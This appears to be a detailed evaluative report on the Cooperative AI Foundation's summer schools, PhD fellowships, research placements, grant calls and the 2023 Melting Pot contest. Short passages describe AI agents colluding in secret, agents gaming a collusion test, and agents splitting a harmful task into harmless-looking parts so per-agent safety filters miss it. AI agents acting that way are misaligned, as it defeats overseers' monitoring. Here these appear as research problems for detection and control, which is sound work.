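CAIF gives only one figure for the effect of the 2024 school, from a survey of participants in which 74% said the school had increased their motivation to pursue a career in cooperative AI. CAIF reported the figure in its list of the year's achievements, and Tilli also gave it in March 2025, when she introduced CAIF's first impact report. Neither account includes the wording of the question, the possible answers or the number of people who replied.

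As with the retreat survey, the number of replies matters. A result of 74% could mean 34 of all 46 attendees, or 17 of 23 respondents, which would be only 37% of attendees.

CAIF did at least ask about careers, which are closer to what it wants to achieve than satisfaction is. Satisfaction is usually high at such events. For example, the AI Education Foundation's *Trustees' Annual Report* (2024) records that an average of 95.5% of survey respondents over four years would recommend its machine learning summer school.

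The answers are still hard to interpret, because everyone at the school had applied and explained their interest in the field to get in. Some of the 26% who did not report an increase may have been fully committed already, while others may have lost interest. For those who said yes, the increase may have been small and faded within weeks. Participants also had a reason to answer positively, since CAIF funds research and was about to open its first PhD fellowship. The survey is reasonable evidence that the school did not discourage most respondents, but it cannot show that anyone's career changed.

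CAIF may already have what it needs for a better test. On the 2024 form, it asked applicants to let it keep and monitor their details for up to seven years, for a database of people in the field. If enough of them agreed, CAIF could compare applicants who narrowly got a place with those who narrowly missed one, and count how many in each group were working on cooperative AI a few years later. The groups would be small, so only a large difference would be convincing. But the applicants who missed out would be a much fairer comparison than students who never applied, because they had also wanted to come.

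## PhD fellowships and research placements run with partners

A doctorate takes several years, compared with a few days for CAIF's summer schools, and often determines what a researcher works on afterwards. CAIF therefore opened a fellowship in autumn 2024 for PhD students who want to work on cooperative AI. It also hoped to become better known to prospective students and their supervisors. In addition, CAIF helps to pay for placements run by partner organisations, in which people spend a few months on a research project under a mentor.

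### Applying for the PhD fellowship

Students who have started a PhD or plan to start one soon can apply from any country and any university department. In the first two rounds, applicants sent a CV, a two-page research proposal, two reference letters and answers to a few short questions. For the 2027 call, applicants no longer need to send the letters.

According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, applications go through a screening and then a full review. Staff review them, with help from outside researchers when needed, and occasionally call an applicant. Applications for the first round closed on 14 October 2024, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley published *Rachel Freedman selected as inaugural Cooperative AI Fellow* (2024) on 30 November, less than seven weeks later. Freedman was a doctoral student there.

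CAIF chooses fellows on three criteria: the potential impact of the proposed research, academic excellence, and commitment to problems that involve several agents. It judges the proposal itself with four further questions:

- How much would the results matter to society if the project succeeded?
- Can this applicant carry it out?
- If the project did not go ahead, would someone else soon do very similar work?
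- Could the research cause harm, for example by helping to build more dangerous systems?

The question about similar work lets selectors consider only part of CAIF's counterfactual effect, because it concerns what other people would do. A student with a neglected topic and a secure stipend would score well even if they would have done the same project without CAIF.

The rules on topics are stricter than those of the NeurIPS workshops. CAIF believes the most important failures of cooperation occur when agents have different goals, so it scores projects lower on impact when all the agents share a goal. Most papers that won prizes at the 2020 and 2021 workshops would have lost marks under this rule. CAIF generally turns down work on making one AI system follow one person's wishes. It also prefers research that could help very large numbers of people over research with narrower uses, such as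 coordination between self-driving cars.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* describes one project that fits these rules. A fellow plans to build a test environment in which several AI agents do research and development, with decoy agents among them that probe whether the others will collude. If it works, developers could test such agents for collusion before releasing them. But someone could also use a good test to train agents that pass it and still collude, which shows why CAIF asks about harm.

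### The first two cohorts

CAIF has published two figures for the number of people who applied in the first round. *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*, from January 2025, gives 177, while the 2024 accounts, which the trustees approved in July 2025, give 150.

| Cohort | Applications | Fellows | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, from the announcement | 177 | 16 | 9.0% |
| 2025, from the accounts | 150 | 16 | 10.7% |
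| 2026 | 240 | 14 | 5.8% |

When it announced the second cohort, CAIF wrote that applications had risen by 35%. That fits the higher figure, since a 35% rise from 177 gives 239. A rise from 150 to 239 would have been about 60%. The accounts may leave out incomplete or ineligible applications, or rely on an early count, but CAIF does not explain the difference in either place.

The Cooperative AI Foundation took the rise in applications as a sign of rapidly growing interest in cooperative AI. However, the accounts show that it found only 45 of the 150 first-round applications (30%) both relevant and of high quality. Many of the other applicants may have just been looking for money for a PhD. Without the same percentage for the second round, we can't tell how many of the 63 extra applications came from people with a serious interest in the field.

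The 30% figure also makes the fellowship look less selective. If 45 applications were good enough, more than one in three of those applicants became a fellow.

Most of the fellows CAIF chose had already begun a doctorate. In their biographies, 12 of the 16 in the first cohort and 9 of the 14 in the second described themselves as PhD students or candidates. Nearly all were in computing, although the second cohort included a statistician and a cognitive scientist.

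Several fellows were students of researchers who had organised, spoken at or written for one of the NeurIPS workshops. In 2025, two were students of Vincent Conitzer at the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL), which Carnegie Mellon University set up with a CAIF grant, and two were students of Stuart Russell at Berkeley. In 2026, two were students of Jakob Foerster at Oxford and one was a student of Ariel Procaccia at Harvard. Another 2025 fellow was working for CAIF as a research engineer.

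A competition that rewards academic excellence and commitment to the subject probably tends to pick the students most likely to do good work, but many of them would have studied cooperation between agents anyway. For these students, the fellowship can only make a difference by improving their work or keeping them in the field longer.

### From full stipends to research budgets

The first call, *Apply to the Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship by October 14th*, advertised up to $40,000 a year plus tuition fees. CAIF would top up a student's total living income to $40,000, so a student with a $25,000 university stipend would get $15,000. A student who already had $40,000 or more would get no stipend but could still have the other benefits, such as invitations to CAIF events. CAIF promised to renew the award every year until the end of the PhD, provided the student kept working on cooperative AI.

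Topping up stipends makes the money go further than paying everyone the same amount, and directs most of it to students with the least funding. It can also save money for a university that cuts its own support when a student wins an outside award. CAIF said it would deal case by case with universities that do not allow partial funding from several sources.

Eight of the first 16 fellows received the full funding package, and CAIF called them scholars. The other eight, called affiliates, received the fellowship's other benefits but not the funding package.

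CAIF recorded £278,142 for PhD fellowships in 2024, 27% of its grant spending. This probably covers one year of the first cohort, because CAIF normally records a grant when it makes the offer but leaves out any part with unmet conditions, and funding for later years depended on the student staying in the field. The amount also fits one year of funding. Eight full stipends of $40,000 would cost about £252,000 at $1.27 to the pound, leaving £26,000 for everything else. The actual split must have been different if some scholars already had stipends or needed help with tuition.

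For 2026, only "a number of exceptional candidates" would receive living expenses from CAIF, according to the copy of the call on Granted AI, a website that lists funding opportunities. The maximum was still $40,000 a year, but CAIF would now pay it for at most three years, and the call no longer listed tuition among the benefits. All fellows would get budgets for conferences and computing. When CAIF announced the cohort in February 2026, it said its scholars had ranked in the top 1% of applicants. Taken literally, that means about two of the 240 applicants, compared with eight scholars the year before.

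The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) has stopped paying stipends to new fellows. In its call for the *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027*, open until 20 December 2026, it says it will not pay tuition or living stipends "this year". Each fellow will get $7,000 a year for conferences and computing, $600 for wellbeing and productivity, and possibly a small equipment grant. Fellowships last one year, and CAIF will extend them if the research stays on topic and its budget allows. CAIF had promised the 2026 scholars up to three years of top-ups, and it does not withdraw that promise in the new call.

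CAIF gives no reason in the call, but there are reasons it could sensibly avoid new three-year commitments. It plans to revise its research priorities in 2027, and its new chief executive has yet to set out a new theory of change. Money may also be tighter, since the main donor's four-year commitment runs out at the end of 2026 if it began in 2023. The call's wording is limited to "this year", so stipends could return once these matters are settled.

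The new terms are much cheaper: a cohort of 14 would cost $106,400 a year, not counting equipment and travel to CAIF's events, while eight full stipends would cost $320,000 before tuition. A stipend could make a PhD possible for someone whose university had no money for them, or free a student from relying on a supervisor's grant for another subject. The new budgets, at $7,600 a year per student, are too little to live on, so they can help only students who have other funding for their living costs. That funding may have become harder to find, because the Future of Life Institute, which also funds PhD students in AI safety, is taking no fellowship applications in autumn 2026 while it reassesses its programme.

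### Placements at PIBBSS and MATS

CAIF also pays for places on existing research programmes for people who are not doing a PhD in the field. The partner running each programme handles recruitment, housing and day-to-day supervision, which suits a charity with few staff.

One partner is Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS), which looks for parallels between intelligence in nature or society and intelligence in machines. It runs a three-month fellowship that pairs researchers with mentors. PIBBSS used CAIF funding to add a cooperative AI track of up to six places to its summer 2025 fellowship, and invited applications from fields such as behavioural economics, political science and anthropology. Fellows would receive $3,000 a month, plus $1,000 a month for housing if they had to move.

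This track was CAIF's most direct attempt to bring in people who study cooperation outside computing, but PIBBSS may not have filled all six places. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers*, which appeared halfway through that summer, names one fellow from the track, Aron Vallinder. He worked with Edward Hughes, a co-author of the 2020 agenda, on how norms of cooperation develop in groups of language-model agents that play economic games. CAIF paid PIBBSS £14,533 (roughly $18,500) in 2024, which at the 2025 rates would cover the stipend and housing of one fellow but not two.

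The other partner, the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS), matches aspiring AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. CAIF sponsored two scholars in 2024–25, Jinyeop Song and Zora Che, both mentored by Max Kleiman-Weiner of the University of Washington. Song worked on measuring how much power a language-model agent has in its environment. Che studied whether language models can judge how reliable their own and other models' knowledge is. Both stayed for the programme's extension phase to write up their work.

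CAIF lists $34,147 for the two placements together, but its accounts record £54,544 for MATS in 2024. At about $1.25 to the pound, that is $68,000, almost exactly twice as much, so $34,147 was most likely the price of one place.

Che was also one of the first 16 PhD fellows, so adding up the participants in CAIF's programmes to measure the growth of the field will count some people more than once.

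### The Cape Town fellowship

The largest of these placements was the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship, which ran in Cape Town from January to April 2026. The nonprofit AI Safety South Africa organised it. CAIF provided money and oversaw the research, PIBBSS contributed its methods and operational help, and the University of Cape Town's AI Initiative was the academic partner.

The organisers wanted to train researchers and make Cape Town a centre for AI safety. They argued that the city would be cheaper than Britain or the United States and easier to reach for people who have trouble getting visas. In its September 2025 notice, *Shape the future of AI safety and human cooperation*, the University of Cape Town invited people at any career stage, from outstanding undergraduates upwards, to apply, and more than 1,000 did.

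The main limit was money. When the organisers appealed for donations on Manifund, a website where donors back individual projects, they could pay for six fellows but wanted 12 to 15. They thought six was too few, because fellows get much of the benefit from one another. They eventually took ten, about one in every hundred applicants.

Each place would cost about $20,500, according to the appeal, with 46% going to stipends, 10% to accommodation, 9% to research managers' salaries and 2% to computing. The company Lambda later donated some computing as well. Ten fellows would therefore cost $205,000. CAIF had pledged $100,000, so it covered about half, or $10,000 per fellow, if it paid the full pledge and costs stayed on plan. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund also contributed.

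The claim about cost seems correct. If a single MATS place cost $34,147, a place in Cape Town cost about 40% less, although the two programmes may not have included the same things.

The fellowship opened with a retreat. Fellows then worked on their own projects, with day-to-day help from research managers. They shared at least eight mentors, including Conitzer, Kleiman-Weiner, CAIF's research director Lewis Hammond, and Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind. Two of CAIF's PhD fellows also helped, Claude Formanek as a research manager and Ratip Emin Berker as an assistant mentor. On 27 March, the Policy Innovation Lab at Stellenbosch University and AI Safety South Africa held a joint workshop, where researchers compared work on AI safety and governance.

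More than 80 guests came to the closing event in April. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* describes three projects from the event. Oscar Duys and Joseph Low presented Habermolt, the debating tool they later took to Seoul and Toronto. Omer Abead designed a way to test whether an agent in a network can tell when it is appropriate to share private information. Akash Kundu worked on agents that cooperate with similar agents, which could prove less fragile than programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves.

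The ten fellows came from South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland. Since each of the six countries outside Africa had at least one fellow, at most four came from South Africa and Sudan. This is a modest number for a programme also presented as an investment in African AI safety research, though some of the benefit would come from events, local staff and the university's involvement.

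CAIF's account, published in June 2026, covers the projects and the closing event but not what the fellows did next. Leo Hyams, the director of AI Safety South Africa, wrote of "phenomenal outcomes" but gave no examples there. The best evidence of what fellows did next comes from other sources and concerns Habermolt, whose developers have since joined Change.org. The Cape Town base has also lasted. In *Apply to the inaugural PIBBSS Winter Research Fellowship*, PIBBSS announced another three-month programme in the city, from November 2026 to February 2027. It covers AI safety in general, so it may or may not include cooperative AI.

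### Doctoral support or short placements

The fellowship and the Cape Town programme differ in length, cost and the people they can reach.

| | Open to | Length | Support per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD scholar, 2025 | Current and future PhD students | Renewable until the PhD ends | Up to $40,000 a year, plus tuition |
| PhD scholar, 2026 | Current and future PhD students | Up to 3 years | Up to $40,000 a year, plus research budgets |
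| PhD fellow, 2027 | Current and future PhD students | 1 year, renewable | $7,600 a year, plus small equipment grants |
| Cape Town fellow, 2026 | Any career stage | 3 months | About $20,500 in total |

Over three years, the full 2026 stipend would cost $120,000, nearly as much as six places in Cape Town. The 2027 terms would cost $22,800 over the same period, slightly more than one place.

One advantage of supporting doctoral students is that their universities have already chosen them and supply a supervisor, an office and several years of training. CAIF adds a relatively small sum to a much larger investment. The risk is that it pays for research that would have happened anyway. Its best protection is the condition that fellows stay in cooperative AI, because doctoral students often change topic. A scholar who changed topic could lose up to $40,000 a year, which is a stronger reason to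 stay than the $7,600 and invitations a 2027 fellow would lose.

A placement can reach people who have no supervisor in the field, and both sides can find out whether the work suits them without a long commitment. Three months is short for a research project, though, and a fellow who then finds no job, PhD place or grant in cooperative AI may have to leave the field. The ten people in Cape Town were also far from typical beginners. Some applicants had published at leading machine learning conferences, and anyone chosen over 99 others probably has good alternatives. The placement may have changed what they worked on without increasing the number of capable AI researchers, though that would still count as success for CAIF's purposes.

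A placement can draw people into the field, and a fellowship can then keep them there. Some of this is already happening, since PhD fellows helped run the Cape Town programme. Three of the four members of the winning team at the 2026 summer school were also PhD fellows, one from the first cohort and two from the second. But the 2027 terms weaken this sequence between the end of a placement and the start of a funded PhD, when a newcomer would most need money.

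The first cohort gives CAIF an unusually good chance to find out how much the stipends mattered. Eight scholars received the full package, and eight affiliates received only the other benefits. In a few years, CAIF could check how many in each group still work on cooperative AI. It could also compare them with the 30 or so applicants it rated highly in the first round but did not select. The groups are small and may have differed from the start, in ranking or in other funding. Still, if the affiliates stayed in the field as often as the scholars did, CAIF would have some grounds for leaving stipends to the universities.

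## Grant calls and how proposals were chosen

CAIF spends more on research grants than on anything else. A grant pays for a specific project, and most of the money has gone to university researchers with established groups.

CAIF made its first grants before it had a regular application process. The Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) lists two that started in 2021: $500,000 over four years to set up FOCAL, and £166,370 for a postdoctoral researcher in Jakob Foerster's new group at Oxford. CAIF wrote on an early version of its website that it could not yet take applications but might make smaller grants in urgent cases. At the end of 2023 it opened the first in a regular series of calls, with four deadlines a year.

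### From proposal to decision

In 2024, every applicant had to write a full proposal, which then went through up to four stages:

1. CAIF's technical staff decided which proposals should go to outside experts.
2. External reviewers, most of them volunteers, assessed those proposals.
3. A grantmaking committee, which included senior researchers who advise CAIF, recommended which projects to fund.
4. The trustees or CAIF's executives made the final decision, depending on the size of the grant.

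CAIF timed the rounds to fit its board meetings so that the trustees could quickly approve a project or ask for changes. But the process became slower and more complicated during the year, according to its *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025*. Staff could not handle all the applications, so CAIF hired extra reviewers. From the third round, after feedback from the trustees, committee members also checked the staff's choices and could overrule them. Each of the two committee stages added about a week.

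The last stage also changed when the executives' limit for approving grants dropped from £200,000 to £50,000. Their limit for other spending stayed the same, so they could approve a £150,000 event by themselves but needed the board's approval for a £60,000 research grant.

This affected most applicants, because CAIF's median grant was close to £150,000. Of the 12 grants it had listed by December 2024, seven were below £200,000, but only one, for £10,000, was below £50,000. Under the new limit, the trustees decide on nearly every research grant.

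CAIF's advisers can apply for grants, and when they do, external reviewers play a larger part in the assessment. Some overlap between judges and applicants is hard to avoid in such a small field. At least four of the 12 grants went to projects led by people who had organised or spoken at the NeurIPS workshops: Foerster, Vincent Conitzer, Natasha Jaques and Ariel Procaccia.

### The yearly record

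| Period | Applications | Awards | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2022 | No figure given | No figure given | £12,750 |
| 2023 | No figure given | 9 recipients | £1,811,577 |
| 2024 | Just over 350 | 3 projects | £657,000 |
| 2025, to July | No figure given | Up to 8 projects | No total given |
| 2026 joint call | No figure given | Not announced by late October | Up to $10 million |

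In 2023, CAIF awarded well over its target of 1.18 million. Its accounts give the target with both pound and dollar signs, but the awards exceeded it in either currency. The largest, £392,695, went to Stanford for a study of how people judge whether an agent has helped or hindered another. Carnegie Mellon received £308,855, almost certainly for FOCAL, which CAIF had supported since 2021. Excluding the Carnegie Mellon grant, the year's awards come to about £1.5 million.

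The following year, the Cooperative AI Foundation funded three of just over 350 applications, or slightly under 0.9%. The payments listed in its accounts match projects at three universities. Researchers at Michigan would measure how well competing AI systems cooperate, a University of Washington group would study how norms emerge among self-interested agents, and a Harvard group would develop AI support for negotiators in humanitarian crises.

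CAIF had also asked two other applicants for revisions. If both succeeded, the acceptance rate would rise to 1.4%, compared with 9% to 11% for the first PhD fellowship cohort. Climate Change AI (2026), a nonprofit that makes grants in another young field, called its programme "exceptionally competitive" after choosing 12 of more than 400 submissions, or about 3%.

CAIF had money left over despite the low success rate. It had planned to commit up to £1.57 million to research in 2024, including fellowships, and later wrote that the successful proposals had used less than half of its grantmaking budget. The three funded projects cost £219,000 each on average, so the full £1.57 million would have paid for about seven projects of that size, or 2% of the 350 applications. CAIF would therefore have had to reject most applications even if it had spent all the money, but it also found too few proposals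 that it wanted to fund.

### Why so few proposals fitted

A large majority of the 2024 proposals were not about cooperative AI. Many of the rest did not match CAIF's priorities. CAIF blamed its own communication, since it had deliberately described the scope as broadly as it could.

The 0.9% rate is therefore a poor guide to a suitable project's chances. CAIF has not published a breakdown of the proposals, but if, for example, 70% were off the subject and half of the rest missed the priorities, about 52 would remain. Three winners out of 52 is a success rate of almost 6%.

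The call also reached people looking for funding of any kind. Vota advertised the July 2024 deadline on ICTworks, a website about technology in international development. According to the notice, a project's results should be relevant to the most advanced AI systems and make a major contribution to AI that benefits society, criteria that researchers in many parts of AI could claim to meet. Below the notice, readers could sign up for news of other opportunities, including funding for humanitarian projects and start-ups.

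CAIF funded one of the three winning proposals after a revision and attached conditions to the other two. It rejected several proposals with promising elements and encouraged the applicants to try again, but they did not. Applicants with little chance often took any feedback as encouragement and resubmitted, so the 350 applications represented fewer than 350 separate projects.

Reviewers added to the workload by passing proposals to the next stage when they were unsure about them, so outside experts spent time on many weak ones. CAIF also gave detailed feedback on many rejected proposals. The work took so much senior staff time that it limited CAIF's other activities.

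CAIF had relied on a committee of outside researchers partly to avoid giving a few staff members too much power. But grantmaking was not its members' main job, and the membership changed between rounds. This made it harder for the committee to learn from earlier decisions, and nobody was directly accountable for the results.

### The cost of a call that rejects nearly everyone

A grant call can help a field even if it funds very few applicants. Hundreds of researchers may read about the field's open questions, and some will spend days thinking about how their own skills apply. Rejected applicants may still pursue their ideas with other funding, or look for a collaborator in the field.

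CAIF probably benefited little in this way in 2024. If most applicants proposed something outside the field, they had either misunderstood the questions or adapted an existing project to fit the call. The number of applications is therefore poor evidence of interest in cooperative AI, as it was with the PhD fellowship.

If each proposal took a week to write, the 350 applications took almost seven years of work in total, for three grants. Most applicants could have used that time for something else, and reviewing the proposals took additional time.

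CAIF does not know why the promising applicants did not apply again. They may have found other funding or decided that trying again was not worth the effort. CAIF had money for several more projects, so helping four or five of these applicants improve their proposals would have done more for the field than attracting another hundred applications.

### The 2025 redesign

CAIF responded by asking most applicants for less work and giving the best ones more help. For 2025, every proposal had to fit at least one of the specific research areas it listed. Applicants first submitted a pre-proposal of up to two pages, due on 18 January 2025 according to Caltech's *Cooperative AI Research Grants 2025*. CAIF would then invite a small number of them to write a full proposal. These applicants would get feedback and could revise their applications before the final decision, which CAIF expected to make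 by May.

This should save applicants a lot of time. If 350 people each spend one day on a pre-proposal and the 20 who are invited spend another five days on a full proposal, they need 450 working days in total. Under the old system, all 350 would have spent five days on a full proposal, for a total of 1,750.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* gave two areas especially high priority. The first was understanding and measuring the capabilities that matter for cooperation, such as the ability to make a believable promise. The second was understanding and measuring propensities, meaning what a system tends to do, such as whether it keeps a promise when it would gain by breaking it. CAIF also explained common reasons for rejection. It was unlikely to fund theory based on assumptions too restrictive to apply to real AI systems, or work with obvious commercial value, which someone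 else would probably pay for. It also did not count helping people cooperate on building AI as cooperative AI.

CAIF cut its grant rounds from four a year to two and gave its staff the job of making final recommendations. Advisers would still review the shortlist and the recommendations, and could submit their own. Giving staff this job makes it clearer who is responsible, but it also gives more influence to a small team, which CAIF had originally tried to avoid. The trustees' control over grants above £50,000 limits that influence.

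CAIF also accepted that it would reject some good proposals by mistake, arguing that the number of useful projects it funds matters more than the number it misses. It expected to cut the resources used in the early stages by about 40% while losing very few good projects. Reviewers could then spend the time saved on improving the strongest proposals.

This argument is reasonable for a funder with too few reviewers, but its weak point is CAIF's belief that exceptional proposals "tend to be easily identified". None of the three winning proposals in 2024 was ready to fund when submitted, so a quick early decision could reject a project that needed only some help. CAIF answered that reviewers could forgive some flaws at the first stage, such as missing technical detail, because applicants would have time to fix them.

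CAIF did not expect to give feedback on rejected pre-proposals, so newcomers would not find out whether their subject was wrong, their method was weak or the competition was just strong. CAIF considered webinars, talks and calls with potential applicants as other ways to explain its priorities, but did not expect to expand them much in the first half of 2025. Until it did, applicants had to rely mostly on the published list of research areas to understand those priorities.

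### The early-career track and the 2025 awards

The redesign also added an early-career track, with grants of up to £100,000 for projects of up to 12 months. One person has to do most of the work on each project. CAIF considers both the value of the project and how much the grant would help a promising researcher's career. It expects most applicants to be within two or three years of finishing a PhD, but will consider slightly more junior or senior people.

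The first award went to Sophia Hatz, an associate professor of peace and conflict research at Uppsala University in Sweden. The grant was 639,830 kronor, or just under £50,000 at 13 kronor to the pound. Hatz planned to find practical ways to measure an AI system's ability to coerce others, and to model the risks at different levels of that ability.

An agent can use believable commitments to make deals as well as threats, so a useful measure has to help developers judge the danger without treating every sign of commitment as harmful. CAIF also needs such measures to apply its own policy of "differential progress".

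Hatz's project fits the priority area on capabilities. A £74,344 grant to Mia Taylor at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, fits the area on propensities. Taylor planned to study goals that concern other agents, such as spite, and whether a model whose training data contains more examples of spiteful behaviour is more likely to become spiteful when developers later train it by trial and reward.

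In July 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation (2025) listed five grants that were not on its earlier list and said it had made four more that year. One of the five, the Harvard project on humanitarian negotiation, appears in the 2024 accounts, so at most eight of the nine were new in 2025. Another was probably one of the two proposals under revision at the end of 2024. Eugene Vinitsky's grant of $150,974 at New York University has a 2024 start date, but the 2024 accounts show no payment to the university.

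CAIF made eight awards by July 2025, compared with three in all of 2024, but some of the eight may not have come through the call. For example, CAIF gave 373,000 kronor to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute for a study partly meant to raise awareness among diplomats, although the call was only for research and excluded advocacy and education. CAIF did not publish the number of pre-proposals with the list of awards, so the 2025 success rate is unknown. It is also unclear whether the narrower scope attracted better proposals or CAIF got better at improving them.

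CAIF wrote in July that it would open new grant applications "in the near future", and the next research call on its blog came 11 months later.

### The joint call of 2026

On 11 June 2026, CAIF and four partners announced a fund of up to $10 million for research on the safety of large groups of AI agents. The partners were Google DeepMind, its parent company's charitable arm Google.org, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government funder. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) gave much the same reason as CAIF's 2024 strategy: testing models one at a time is not enough.

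Applicants could choose between two tiers, both open to projects lasting one or two years. The first offered up to $300,000 for exploratory research, pilot studies and focused technical work. The second offered $300,000 to $1 million for more ambitious or collaborative projects. The whole fund would cover 33 projects at the first tier's maximum or ten at the second's.

The research agenda, Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, has four parts:

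- **Test environments.** Researchers would build realistic settings, such as simulated markets, where agents interact for long periods with tools and memory. Running many advanced agents is expensive, so one option is to train smaller models to imitate them.
- **Groups of agents.** Researchers would study how the behaviour of single agents leads to failures or new abilities in a group. For example, several agents might split a harmful task into harmless-looking parts, so that safety filters on each agent miss it.
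- **Infrastructure.** Researchers would test and strengthen the systems that agents use to identify themselves, build a reputation and make commitments. Methods designed for people may fail because someone can copy an agent many times or delete it.
- **Oversight and control.** Researchers would develop ways to detect secret cooperation between agents, trace a failure to its source, and slow or stop a group that becomes unstable.

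All four parts concern agents that belong to different people or organisations, and the funders rejected solutions that rely on one operator controlling every agent. They also excluded simple games unless the applicant had a credible way to extend the results to realistic agents. For instance, an applicant studying two programs in a prisoner's dilemma would have to show how the results could apply to language-model agents with tools and memory.

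This precise description should prevent much of the confusion of 2024, but it leaves out a large part of cooperative AI. The funders excluded work meant mainly to help people cooperate, including negotiation support and tools for democratic institutions. The Harvard project on humanitarian negotiation, one of the three that CAIF funded in 2024, would probably not have qualified, and neither would most of the tools at CAIF's workshop in Seoul, which took place while the call was open.

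Every applicant again had to submit a full proposal, without the short first stage that CAIF had introduced in 2025. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, reviewers would consider usual criteria such as scientific quality, cost and the team's expertise, as well as whether commercial incentives were unlikely to lead companies to solve the problem. Each funder could add its own conditions to the projects it paid for. Universities and nonprofits anywhere in the world could apply, while independent researchers needed a nonprofit to manage the money. Companies could take part in projects but not lead them.

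The announcements do not include CAIF's share of the $10 million. It is probably small, since CAIF's grants in 2024, including fellowships, came to only about $1.3 million. The full fund is nearly three times all the grants CAIF recorded from July 2022 to the end of 2024.

CAIF's 2025 report on risks from groups of AI agents was one of three papers that inspired the call, along with one each from Google DeepMind and ARIA. Schmidt Sciences managed the applications, which spared CAIF much of the administrative work that had overwhelmed its staff in 2024. The partnership also advances CAIF's goal of persuading other funders to support the field.

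Applications closed on 8 August, and the funders expected to announce their decisions in autumn 2026. By 26 October, the Cooperative AI Foundation had not announced any awards on its blog.

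## The Melting Pot Contest of 2023

Researchers who apply for a grant choose their own project, but in a contest everyone works on the same problem, so the organisers can compare the results. CAIF ran its first contest in autumn 2023 with researchers from MIT and Google DeepMind, as part of the NeurIPS conference. Teams built agents for four computer games in which the players' interests partly conflict, and the organisers tested each agent with players it had not encountered before.

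### Testing agents with strangers

The games came from Melting Pot, a set of tests that DeepMind released in 2021 for multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by trial and reward in an environment they share. Agents that learn together can become very good at dealing with one another and still fail with anyone else. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, therefore proposed judging agents by how well they do with unfamiliar partners. Their tests have four parts:

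- **The substrate** is the game itself, including the map, the objects and the rules.
- **The background population** is a group of agents that DeepMind trained in advance.
- **The focal population** is the group of agents under test.
- **A scenario** is a substrate with a particular background population in it.

Researchers can train focal agents in the substrate for as long as they like, but the agents do not meet the background population until the test. Leibo and colleagues compared this to making self-driving cars. A company cannot know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority, so they have to drive well in both cases. Melting Pot has "visitor" scenarios, in which background agents outnumber focal agents, and "resident" scenarios, in which focal agents are the majority.

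The main score is the average reward of the focal agents. It does not count what happens to the background agents, and this omission had a large effect on the contest.

### A harvest that can collapse

*Commons Harvest*, one of the Melting Pot substrates, shows how this works. Players get one point for each apple they eat. An eaten apple can grow back, but the chance depends on how many apples remain close to the empty spot. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022), in *Melting Pot 2.0*, give the probabilities, from which the average waits follow:

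| Apples left nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 2.5% | 40 steps |
| 2 | 0.5% | 200 steps |
| 1 | 0.1% | 1,000 steps |
| None | 0% | Never regrows |

Suppose four apples grow close together, far from any others. A lone agent can eat one, wait about 40 steps for it to grow back, and eat again. In 1,000 steps it gets about 25 apples. If it eats all four right away, it gets only four, and the patch never grows back.

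With seven players, an equal share of those 25 apples is between three and four. A player that strips the patch gets four immediately and can move on to another. Even a player that would rather wait has a reason to take the last apple, because someone else may take it first. If everyone reasons this way, the players destroy every patch and end up with far less than they could have had.

Agents that train together may learn restraint, but a scenario tests whether they still show it among unfamiliar agents. In one, five focal agents share the map with two background agents that eat without restraint. The focal agents have to leave enough apples for the patches to regrow and also drive the background agents away, which they can do by firing a beam at them. Agents that have only met restrained players may not have learned to do this.

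### The four contest games

Melting Pot had more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios by 2022. The contest organisers chose four substrates that require different kinds of cooperation.

| Substrate | Players | Source of conflict |
|---|---|---|
| *Clean Up* | 7 | Apples grow only if players clean a river, but players earn points only by eating apples |
| *Allelopathic Harvest* | 16 | Berries ripen fastest if everyone plants the same colour, but players prefer different colours |
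| *Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix: Arena* | 8 | Players collect resources that stand for cooperating or defecting, which set the payoffs when two players meet |
| *Territory: Rooms* | 9 | Players claim walls by colouring them, and can break into other rooms and eliminate the players there |

*Allelopathic Harvest* is a bargaining problem. It starts with equal numbers of red, green and blue plants, and berries ripen three times as fast if all the plants are the same colour. A player gets two points for a berry of its favourite colour and one for any other. A player that prefers green gains even if everyone plants red, because three red berries are worth more than one green berry. But it would gain more if everyone planted green, and all players would rather eat than plant.

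The background agents followed set patterns of behaviour. In *Clean Up*, for example, some never cleaned the river, some took turns cleaning and eating, and others cleaned only when enough other players did. DeepMind's researchers trained agents to carry out simple behaviours and used short scripts to switch between them.

### Rules, money and turnout

The contest ran on AIcrowd, a website that hosts AI competitions. Teams of up to ten people could submit agents twice a day from 31 August until 18 November 2023. They could use any training method, or none. The agents could not send each other messages, but they could signal through their actions in the game.

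AIcrowd listed prizes of $5,000, $3,000 and $2,000 for the top three teams. Winners had to release their code under an open-source licence to collect the money. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest* also advertised up to $50,000 in computing credits and $10,000 in travel grants to support people from underrepresented groups, but AIcrowd's *MeltingPot Challenge 2023 Official Rules* list only $20,000 for travel and computing combined.

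CAIF and Google DeepMind sponsored the contest, but CAIF's accounts do not show its total cost. The accounts list a £110,044 grant to MIT in 2023 but not its purpose. The grant probably paid for work on the contest, since the lead organiser, Rakshit Trivedi, was a researcher at MIT.

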